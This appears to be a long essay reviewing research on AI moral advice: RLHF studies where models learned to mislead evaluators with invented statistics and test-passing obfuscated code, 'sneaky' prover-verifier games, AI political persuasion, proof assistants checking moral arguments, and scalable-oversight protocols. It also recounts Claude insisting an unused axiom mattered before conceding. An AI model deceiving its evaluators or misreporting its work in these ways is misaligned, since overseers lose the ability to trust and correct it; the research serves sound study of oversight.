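| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Highest possible ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
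| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models barely improved at the tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that approval of the reading model trained on general preferences rose 9.4 points, while its correctness rose 1.8 points. With the other reward, evaluators' error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

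Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selected quotations and arguments with fallacies that were harder to spot. The programming model learned to write tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few simple ones that evaluators thought of. One detection method had identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the programming model's code.

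The time limits matter, since a trustee can spend weeks on a decision. The models were also small by current standards. But a lack of effort doesn't explain why the evaluators did worse. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

This is the closest experimental evidence for Dickens's worry about training a model on philosophers' grades. Flattery is a related risk. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when training on human preferences makes a model more likely to agree with its users. A philosopher who shares a model's mistaken premise would be especially likely to give it a high grade.

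### Training a model to be easy to check

Wen and colleagues showed that training can make mistakes harder to find, whereas Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make them easier to find. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

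Kirchner and colleagues then trained a prover against a much smaller verifier. They rewarded the prover for solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. After each round they trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, and the prover started again.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Human checkers also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained that prover on human reactions. By the end they judged its solutions as accurately as the original model's, and more of its solutions were correct. However, they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, according to a pilot study that may have had design flaws. The method may therefore make the sneaky prover better at deceiving people,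 as well as making the helpful prover's solutions clearer.

It also made the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 points, with 60% of answers correct instead of 80%. They avoid it by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiment the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a model trained by a version of the older method got only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

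The first of two limits that matter for moral advice is the gap in ability. Kirchner and colleagues had good results with a verifier that used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Better settings might have fixed this, but the researchers suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the job.

Both methods also need an answer key during training to mark which solutions are correct. For moral questions, developers would have to supply their own verdicts. A prover that argued against the developers' ethics would then count as the "sneaky" one, even if it was right.

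### When the checker knows too little

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had existing models question each other, without training them. One model, the prover, chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims. Another, the verifier, accepts the case, rejects it, or challenges the claim that looks weakest, which the prover must then defend. Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

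The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge in many fields. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the odds that an accepted answer is correct divided by the odds for all answers.

| Prover and verifier | Test | All answers correct | Accepted answers correct | Ratio from acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
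| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76.8% | 84.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77.8% | 97.6% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.1% | 15.2% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 40.0% | 41.4% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 45.6% | 59.0% | 1.7 |

The ratio of 12 is the most encouraging, but it is imprecise because this verifier accepted only about 85 answers, two of them wrong. It also rejected many correct answers, so it was more reliable but less complete.

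On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were less likely to be correct than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all, which were on the hardest questions. Even the strongest pair had this problem in engineering, where 31% of the accepted answers were correct compared with 56% of the others, though there were only 25 engineering questions.

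A verifier can notice that one step doesn't follow from another without knowing much about the subject, but it needs some knowledge of the subject to notice that the prover has confidently stated a false fact. A mistaken moral premise is more like the false fact, because an adviser can build a consistent case on it. Questioning the adviser would then help only if the listener already had some idea of what was wrong with the premise.

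These results also assume that the prover is defending the answer it considers best. Sedoc and colleagues warn that the method could fail if the prover tries to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

### Persuasion on political questions

Political questions are closer to moral ones than quiz questions are, because people disagree about values as well as facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of how AI systems change political views, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

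Conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. In a follow-up with one model a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many checkable claims. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, and appealing to the listener's moral values worked worse. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made claims that were 62% accurate when told to provide facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

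The number of claims seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether they were true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A fact-checker could remove the false claims, but that would not show whether the political position was right.

The 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supports this explanation. Its AI systems beat elite debaters by 4.6 points. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers then coached the debaters for about eight hours and made the AI write at human length and speed, the AI's lead disappeared. The AI was still about as persuasive as a coached world-class debater, so slowing an adviser down gives the listener time to think but doesn't make the adviser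 harmless.

These effects extend beyond opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour in experiments that included petitions.

Warning people in advance can make them harder to persuade. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their views, and the warning helped protect them. But a warning can also make people resist correct arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question conflicted with the consensus among economists. ChatGPT argued for the consensus, and on average people's belief in the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale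 from 0 to 4. It was less persuasive when people had been led to see it as politically biased. If the economists are right, this distrust made people less likely to give up a false belief.

In the model's terms, a warning lowers the listener's estimate of *q*, the probability that the adviser takes the true side. That is useful if the estimate was too high, but the warning doesn't by itself help the listener tell the adviser's good arguments from its bad ones.

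### How good does moral advice seem?

In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The word "correct" in that list can mislead. Participants said which advice seemed correct to them, and there was no answer key to check their ratings against. GPT-4o may have given better advice, but the ratings would look the same if it had instead written in a style that people like or given verdicts that more of them already agreed with.

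In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people approved of the trained model more often. The researchers had an answer key, so they could see that the model had mostly become better at winning approval. Without the key, the training would have looked like a success. A study of moral advice has no answer key and must rely on approval ratings alone.

Those ratings are still some evidence. In the quiz experiment people accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, and it would be surprising if people did much better than chance on factual questions but no better than chance on moral ones. But researchers can't measure that ratio for moral questions, and it probably varies from question to question. People may, for example, judge advice about a broken promise well but advice about future generations poorly.

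The study of expert persuaders also included an experiment on a real moral choice. AI systems and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. Donations are a more concrete outcome than ratings, because people gave up money they could have kept. But an AI could raise just as much for a useless charity, so the result doesn't show whether people ought to have given the money or whether another charity would have used it better.

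### Can training make a model right without making it persuasive?

An ideal moral adviser would convince people when, and only when, it was right. Dickens has sketched a way to train for this. A model would learn from human approval as usual, but approval of a provably wrong answer would count against the model.

Suppose a model argues that 8,633 is prime and convinces the graders. Ordinary training on approval would reward the model. Dickens's scheme would penalize it, because the factors 89 and 97 show that the graders were wrong, and the penalty could be larger for a more convincing argument.

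Some evidence suggests this could work on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of predicted approval, and these models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when wrong. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover, which had to be both correct and convincing, became easier to judge. A model might also learn to sound confident only when its answer is well supported, which would help if its confident tone is part of what misleads people.

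The scheme doesn't cover moral arguments, where people need it most, because nobody can prove a moral argument wrong in the way that two factors prove a number composite. If the training included moral questions, a convincing but mistaken argument would escape the penalty and earn the full reward for approval. Developers would have to leave such questions out and hope that what the model learned from other questions carried over to ethics.

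Training sometimes carries over in this way. Language models trained to behave badly in one narrow area can start behaving badly in others, apparently because they have learned something general about being bad. A model might similarly learn a general habit of not being convincing when it is wrong, or a narrower habit of not being convincing when someone can prove it wrong. Both habits earn the same reward during training, but only the first would help with moral advice.

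Dickens concedes that the scheme probably wouldn't work, for the same reasons that reinforcement learning probably isn't enough to prevent AI systems from acquiring bad goals. A model could collect the rewards by pretending to be bad at persuasion while keeping the skill. It is also unclear whether the scheme would reduce or increase the overall risk. Dickens still suspects there is some way to train for correctness without persuasiveness, and offers the sketch mainly as an alternative to current methods, which make models disproportionately good at sounding persuasive.

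Researchers could partly answer this by training a model this way on mathematics and programming, then measuring how often it persuades people of true and false claims in history. If it persuaded people of false claims as often as an ordinary model did, there would be little reason to expect an improvement in ethics. If it did so less often, that would be encouraging, but the model might have learned to be careful only where someone could catch it, and historians can eventually expose many false claims about the past.

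## Which parts of a moral argument can a proof assistant check?

John Locke thought that people could work out morality as rigorously as geometry. His example in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) was that where there is no property, there is no injustice. He took property to be a right to something and injustice to be the violation of such a right, so the conclusion follows from the definitions alone, but it doesn't establish who has a right to what. Locke never developed the whole system, though a friend urged him to. Spinoza had already attempted one in his *Ethics* (1677), which derives more than 250 propositions from definitions and axioms in the style of Euclid, but readers have never accepted its axioms the way they accept Euclid's.

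A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion of a moral argument follows from its premises. Software can also help check whether the premises are consistent, which matters because a valid argument from contradictory premises is worthless. An automated theorem prover searches for a contradiction, and a program called a model finder searches for a small imaginary situation in which all the premises hold. Finding such a situation shows that the premises are consistent. If neither program finds anything, we still don't know whether they are.

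A proof assistant cannot check whether an argument's premises, whether factual or moral, are true. It takes them as given, though it can list exactly which ones a proof used.

### From a thousand happy people to a million drab lives

The best-known test case, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the question of which of several possible populations would be better. The charity's trustee faces a version of this question, because preventing a disaster also affects how many people will ever live. In the example below, welfare is a measure of how well a life goes, and any life with welfare above zero is worth living.

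| Population | People | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 at 101, and 1,000 more at 10 | 111,000 | 55.5 |
| B | 2,000 at 60 | 120,000 | 60 |

Going from A to A+ makes each of the original people slightly better off and adds a thousand people whose lives are worth living. Nobody loses, so A+ seems better than A. Going from A+ to B raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality. Half the people drop from 101 to 60, but the worse-off half gain more than that, so B seems better than A+. "Better than" also seems to be transitive, meaning that if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z*. It follows that B is better than A. In Lean the whole argument takes a few lines:

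```
theorem b_beats_a (Pop : Type) (better : Pop → Pop → Prop)
    (A Aplus B : Pop)
    (h1 : better Aplus A)
    (h2 : better B Aplus)
    (trans : ∀ x y z, better x y → better y z → better x z) :
    better B A := trans B Aplus A h2 h1
```

The lines labelled *h1*, *h2* and *trans* are the premises. The last line contains the conclusion and its proof, which applies transitivity (*trans*) to *h1* and *h2*.

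Many people could accept B, but the same reasoning applies to B. We can raise everyone in it to 60.6, add 2,000 people at 6, and then level all 4,000 to 36. Each round doubles the population and multiplies welfare by 0.6. After ten rounds there are 1,024,000 people with a welfare of about 0.6, and the argument ranks them above the original thousand. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that, however large and happy a population is, some much larger one would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ranking populations by total welfare leads directly to this conclusion, but the argument here is more troubling because it doesn't assume that total welfare is what counts.

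A reader who can't accept the conclusion has to give up a premise, but the proof doesn't show which one. Each option in the table is logically consistent.

| Give up | A ranking that does this | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A+ is better than A | By average welfare | Adding people with good lives can make things worse even when everyone else gains |
| B is better than A+ | By the welfare of the best-off person | A fairer distribution and a higher total count for nothing |
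| Transitivity | A+ over A, B over A+, A over B | Whichever of the three you choose, another is better |
| No premise | By total welfare | The repugnant conclusion |

### Impossibility theorems

Someone might suspect that the trouble creeps in over ten rounds of small concessions. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a theorem that needs only one. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives its four conditions, which in simplified form are:

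1. Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
2. Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
3. Take any group at a high level of welfare, and choose a low level and one in between. For some larger group at the low level, it is at least as good to put everybody at the level in between.
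4. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first, which is equal, is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

The argument starts with the excellent population from the first condition. The second condition allows us to make everyone in it slightly better off and add people with a welfare of 1. If we add enough of them, the third condition makes it at least as good to give everybody a welfare of 2. Raising everybody to 3 is then an improvement by the fourth condition, so the final population is better than the excellent one. But 3 is still a very low level of welfare, so by the first condition the final population can't be better.

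*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Arrhenius's view that a related theorem "challenges the very existence of a satisfactory population ethics". Eckersley proposed treating such theorems as reasons for uncertainty instead, and argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should leave some outcomes unranked. He also proved that this uncertainty can't be limited to a single comparison. Anyone who is sure that A+ is better than A and that B is better than A+ must also be sure that B is better than A, so anyone who doubts that conclusion must also doubt at least one of the earlier steps.

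Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that two popular ideas about freedom and agreement can conflict. In his example, there is one copy of a racy novel, which either a prude or his neighbour could read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and least like it to go unread. If each man has the final say over his own reading, the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so if unanimous preferences also count, each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others.

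Other theorems lead to a positive conclusion. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that a social planner who meets certain conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's individual utilities, which is close to utilitarianism. When Dickens summarised the theorem in the post on moral proofs, a commenter pointed out that the summary left out the condition that the planner's own preferences obey the standard axioms for choices under risk. Critics have disputed this condition. Suppose two patients with equal claims need the only available kidney. Many people would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them, but a planner who obeys the axioms and thinks the two outcomes equally good would consider the coin toss no better than choosing a patient directly.

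Researchers have already used proof assistants to check theorems of this kind. These theorems all grew out of Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no way of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) report in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* that Arrow's original statement was false for more than three candidates, and that published variations by two other authors also had counterexamples. Holliday and colleagues also value formalisation for tracking which assumptions each result needs, since an unnecessary assumption often points to a more general theorem.

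### A contradiction that readers had missed

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down an argument that a God-like being necessarily exists. It isn't a moral argument, but it depends on which properties are "positive", a notion about as hard to pin down as goodness. In 2013 the theorem prover Leo-II found that the axioms in Gödel's manuscript contradict one another.

Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that entails everything true of that thing, but he forgot to require that the thing have the property. A property that nothing could have trivially entails everything, so by his definition it is an essence of every object. He also said that an object exists necessarily only if something has each of its essences in every possible world. His axioms imply that some object could meet this condition, but the empty property makes that impossible. *Computer Science and Metaphysics*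 (2019) reports that Leo-II used this kind of property to derive the contradiction. Another logician, Dana Scott, had added the missing requirement when he copied out the argument, so the version most philosophers discussed was unaffected.

Scott's version has a different problem, called modal collapse. Its axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have gone differently. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, lists the assumptions behind every theorem in a large study of these arguments. He also turned the arguments' steps into 294 problems for automated provers, which solved 232 within a minute each. Software can therefore do most of this logical work without human help, but a believer who learns about the collapse still has to decide whether to accept it or look for better axioms.

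### Premises that the authors left out

The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive human rights from the bare fact that people act. His argument runs roughly as follows. I act for purposes, so I must regard my purposes as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary goods. I must therefore claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

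Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote this argument out in Isabelle. They needed premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, then it ought to come about, provided that it is possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.
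- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.

They also had to interpret Gewirth's "necessarily" as a kind of necessity that covers sentences such as "I am here now", which are true whenever anyone says them. With these additions, Isabelle verified the proof in under a second, and a model finder confirmed that the premises were consistent.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the problems they fixed minor, and logically they are. But the moral argument depends heavily on the first premise they added, because it moves from what an agent values to what ought to happen. A sceptic can agree that I can't achieve anything without my freedom and still deny that anyone has a duty to respect it, and can now identify this premise as the one to reject.

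Arguments in public debates leave out even more. In a study for Germany's research ministry, Betz and Cacean mapped the arguments about climate engineering (large-scale interventions such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth). In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) formalised the arguments about risk from this map. They tested seven claims that one argument supports or attacks another, and a model finder produced a counterexample to each claim as stated.

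Three added premises repaired all seven. The first is that climate engineering is wrong if it could be catastrophic. The second is that deploying it is wrong if every individual intervention is wrong. The third is that preventing climate change in other ways, such as cutting emissions, is not wrong. The second and third are easy to accept, but the first is highly contestable, since almost any large policy could conceivably end in catastrophe. Readers of the original debate could easily have accepted the first premise without noticing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller point out that people still have to think of the candidate premises, and the software only tests whether they make the repair.

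### The choice of logic

One of the climate arguments also needed a stronger logic, in which whatever is possibly possible is possible. Moral arguments often require a choice of logic, because ordinary logic has no symbol for "ought" and logicians have proposed many rules for it.

In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used such a logic to study Parfit's argument in Isabelle. They rank possible worlds from better to worse. Something ought to be the case under a condition if it is true in all the best worlds where that condition is true. They then define "A is better than B" to mean that, if one of the two must exist, A is permitted and B is forbidden.

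Their premises are that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. In their version, A+ leaves the original people as well off as they were in A. Isabelle's tools found these premises inconsistent if the ranking of worlds is transitive, and consistent if it isn't. The philosopher Larry Temkin had proposed giving up transitivity altogether, but the software found that two less drastic changes also remove the contradiction. One requires transitivity only for "strictly better", not for "equally good". The other requires only that no chain of strictly better worlds leads back to its start. A third weakening, which allows for differences too small to notice, did not remove the contradiction.

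However, whether the first two options work depends on how the encoding represents a population. Parent and Benzmüller allow one population to correspond to several possible worlds of different value. Suppose instead that each population is a single world. If A is strictly better than B, and B is strictly better than A+, the first option implies that A is strictly better than A+, which contradicts the premise that A+ is at least as good as A. The second option still works in their version, because A and A+ can be equally good. It fails for the populations in the table because the original thousand people each gain a point in A+, which makes A+ strictly better than A and completes a cycle.

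The definition of "best" also matters. The best worlds could be those at least as good as every other, or those that no other world is better than. Under the second definition, all three premises are consistent with a fully transitive ranking, provided there are infinitely many worlds, each better than the last. Parent and Benzmüller consider this solution questionable. The software confirmed the contradiction only for up to seven worlds, so they proved the general result by hand.

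A trustee who hears only that a computer has found a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion would not know about these technical choices, though each one affects which moral views are ruled out.

### Do the formal words mean what the moral words mean?

In the Lean theorem about populations, *better* is only a name, so the kernel would accept the same proof if someone replaced the word throughout with *worse* or *heavier*. Ethics has no vetted library like Mathlib that defines harm, rights or goodness. Even in mathematics, automatically checking whether a formal statement matches the informal one is a fundamental challenge, according to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025).

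The formalisation of Gewirth states its premise about interference as an "if and only if", so whenever a person's well-being is impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. If an avalanche buries a hiker, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with the hiker's well-being. Gewirth surely didn't mean that, but a kernel can't check whether a premise matches what he meant.

The gap is wider in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022), which formalises Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Singh represents a principle as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan to get easy money". The rule forbids a principle if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone followed the principle. False promises fail this test because lenders would stop believing them.

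With this rule as an axiom, Isabelle proved that lying is forbidden and joking is permitted. Singh supplied the definitions of lying and joking, and the assumption that nobody would believe a statement if everyone lied about it. Using the software, Singh also discovered that the rule produces a contradiction when applied to empty principles such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore limits it to "well-formed" principles, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal.

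Read literally, though, the printed definition of "well-formed" requires much more. In this kind of logic, "if C then G" is false only when C is true and G is false. The definition denies this statement for every possible world, so it requires the circumstances to hold everywhere and the act and the goal to occur nowhere. Nobody then ever follows the principle, so the claim "if everyone followed it, it would fail" is automatically true. On this reading, the ban on lying follows even without the assumption about trust that was supposed to explain it.

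Singh's system also permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defended this verdict on the grounds that the murderer is hiding his intentions. Singh wrote Korsgaard's assumptions into the theorem, but according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use them, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The system therefore reached Korsgaard's verdict without her argument, though someone who compared only the verdicts would have counted this as a success.

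### Moral proofs written by language models

All of these formalisations took expert work. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to automate that work with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The model explained why everyday actions, such as crushing a frog, are wrong, and translated its explanation into formal rules. A solver tried to build a proof from these rules, and the model then filled in missing steps and dropped unnecessary ones.

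After three rounds, 65.1% of the explanations for easier cases were logically valid, compared with 22.9% when the model reasoned step by step. For harder cases, the share rose from 10.3% to 55.2%. The model's accuracy at naming the violated moral principle improved much less, from 54.5% to 57.6% on the easier cases and from 54.1% to 59.1% on the harder ones.

Quan and colleagues supplied the moral principles, including the rule that physically harming an animal violates a duty of care. The solver also accepted approximate matches between words. In the frog example, the model's argument was that crushing is compression and compression is a pushing force, and the solver counted "pushing force" as a close enough match for "physical harm". By the same reasoning, nudging a dog off the sofa would violate the duty of care.

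In 2026 Dickens tried something more ambitious and asked Claude for new impossibility theorems, in three sessions with different instructions. The first proof showed that being uncertain between moral theories doesn't get around Arrhenius's theorem. Dickens found the idea somewhat interesting but the result obvious. The second was about people who want both to maximise welfare and to reduce the most serious individual complaints. The conclusion was that their values either violate transitivity or reduce to a single scale, but this followed entirely from how the proof defined reducing complaints. The third listed five reasonable rules for a well-behaved AI agent and showed that no agent could follow them all. Dickens recognised it as a trivial special case of Sen's theorem.

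A commenter who knew Arrhenius's work in detail was also unimpressed. Arrhenius's theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking of populations, so it obviously still applies to one produced by averaging over several theories. Claude had also introduced an axiom called Agreement that its proof never used. It nearly admitted this, then insisted that the axiom mattered, and finally conceded that it didn't. Another proof included the abbreviation "e.g." in what was meant to be a formal axiom.

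A proof assistant would have caught some of these faults. Lean would reject an axiom containing "e.g.", and a list of the premises used would have shown that Agreement was not among them. A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is interesting, and Dickens thinks finding an interesting one is the difficult part. The proofs in this field are usually short, but someone has to find a set of premises that conflict in a way people can learn something new from. Dickens suggests having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs while another model filters out the trivial ones.

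Newer systems have made the technical work easier. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), which applies voting theory to the training of AI systems, includes a counterexample whose proof GPT-6 completed and the human authors then verified. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes AI agents that edit Isabelle files, search for useful facts and inspect unfinished proofs, though these agents worked on programming languages. An AI system has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and most machine-written moral theorems are far simpler, so a lack of logical skill is unlikely to be the obstacle to producing them.

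### Who chooses the premises?

An adviser could use the population argument to steer the trustee in either direction. To persuade the trustee that larger populations are better, it can use the Lean proof above, which concludes that B is better than A. An adviser with the opposite aim can start from the trustee's conviction that B is not better than A, keep transitivity and the step from A+ to B, and prove that A+ is not better than A, so that adding people with good lives was no improvement. The kernel accepts both proofs, and for each proof, many people would find every premise plausible.

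The trustee can partly guard against this by asking for the theorem in Arrhenius's form, as a list of statements that can't all be true, and then choosing which one to give up. But the adviser still decides which statements go on the list. Most moral views have some unwelcome consequence, so a capable adviser could produce a correct impossibility theorem against every view except the one it prefers. That view would then appear to be the only one without a theorem against it, but only because the adviser chose not to look for one.

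## Can human moral judgements take the place of axioms in a proof system?

Letting people supply the premises can stop an adviser from picking convenient ones. Suppose the charity's trustees agree on a procedure before they consult the adviser. A panel will consider 1,000 short cases, each a choice between helping one person alive today and helping ten people in the future. If the panel prefers to help the future people in more than half of the cases, the charity will spend its money on preventing disasters. Putting 1,000 cases to a panel takes a long time, so the adviser predicts the answers and reports that the procedure would result in spending on prevention. The trustees now have to check a claim about the result of a procedure, which is much more definite than a claim about what is right.

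A more ambitious procedure could let the panel hear arguments, revise its views and answer questions that depend on its earlier answers. Some philosophers think moral truth is what people would conclude after ideal reflection. If they are right, the output of a good enough procedure might be strong evidence of moral truth.

Two papers from 2026 are about how a prover could convince a weak verifier of the output of a computation that consults human judgement. Applying their results to ethics is an interpretation. Chen and colleagues' main example is an AI model that writes a long legal contract, where a person can judge whether each passage is correct. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, consider a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and determines which laws the company has broken.

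### Why the classical protocols fail

Both papers represent human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a proof system can query but not inspect. In the charity's case, the oracle is the panel. For a question about the contents of the web, the oracle would be a database.

Sum-check doesn't work with an arbitrary oracle. The sum uses only 0s and 1s, but at the end the verifier evaluates the formula at random values such as 5 and 7. Suppose the trustees number their cases in binary, so that each case is a string of ten 0s and 1s. The panel can answer case 0000000110, but the verifier can't look up an answer for a string of 5s and 7s, because no case has that number. The proof of IP = PSPACE relies on evaluating the formula at such values, and the theorem doesn't carry over to computations with arbitrary oracles.

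No protocol can fix this for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this for computations that query an oracle with random answers. Their result holds even if the prover and verifier can interact, and even if the verifier only needs protection from provers with limited computing power. The difficulty, Chen and colleagues explain, is that the output may depend on every answer. Suppose the charity's procedure recommended prevention whenever the panel chose the future people in an even number of cases. Misreporting one answer would then reverse the recommendation. A verifier who checked 900 of the 1,000 answers would still miss a single false one 10% of the time, so checking would take almost as much work as running the whole procedure.

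Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two provers argue for opposite answers before a human judge. This avoids the impossibility if one prover is truthful and as capable as the other. However, debate still faces the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents an argument whose flaw is so hard to find that the honest debater can't point to it either (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*).

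### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

A sensible procedure would not depend on whether a count is even. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They think it is natural to expect robustness when the oracle is human judgement. People make mistakes, so an output that would flip if a few answers changed isn't very meaningful.

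The charity's majority rule is robust when the vote isn't close. Suppose the panel would really prefer the future people in only 380 of the 1,000 cases. To report a majority for prevention, the adviser has to misstate at least 121 answers, or 12.1% of them. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols would take advantage of this as follows:

1. The adviser lists every question in the procedure with the panel's answer, and sends the trustees a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. If it later alters an entry, the entry will no longer match the fingerprint.
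2. It proves that the procedure, given these answers, recommends prevention. This step is pure calculation and needs no oracle, so existing protocols can handle it.
3. The trustees choose some entries at random, and the adviser reveals them.
4. The trustees put those questions to the panel, and accept the claim only if every answer matches.

Each random check has an 87.9% chance of missing the false answers, so the chance that 90 checks all miss them is about 1 in 110,000. In general, if a false output requires more than a fraction *ε* of the answers to be wrong, the probability that *t* checks all miss the wrong ones is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Chen and colleagues use 2/*ε* checks, which brings this probability below 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers it further. The number of checks depends on *ε* and not on the length of the list, so a procedure with a million cases needs no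 more checks than one with a thousand.

Chen and colleagues also cover procedures in which later questions depend on earlier answers. They count an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the procedure reached. So if an early mistake leads to a completely different series of questions, and all the later answers are accurate, the list contains one wrong answer. A procedure is robust only if its output survives that kind of mistake too.

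A single query is enough if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. A false list of answers then disagrees with the true polynomial at almost every point, so the verifier can test the list at one random point. Chen and colleagues suggest that a database could be extended to such a polynomial. But the verifier would then have to query the extended version at inputs like the strings of 5s and 7s, and a panel can't answer questions that correspond to no case.

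### Rewinding the prover

The fingerprint stops the adviser from changing its list after learning which entries the trustees want to see. It relies on unproved cryptographic assumptions, and Guan and colleagues question whether that is prudent now that AI is bringing more scrutiny to such assumptions. Their own protocol needs no fingerprint because it uses something a verifier can do to an AI model but not to a person.

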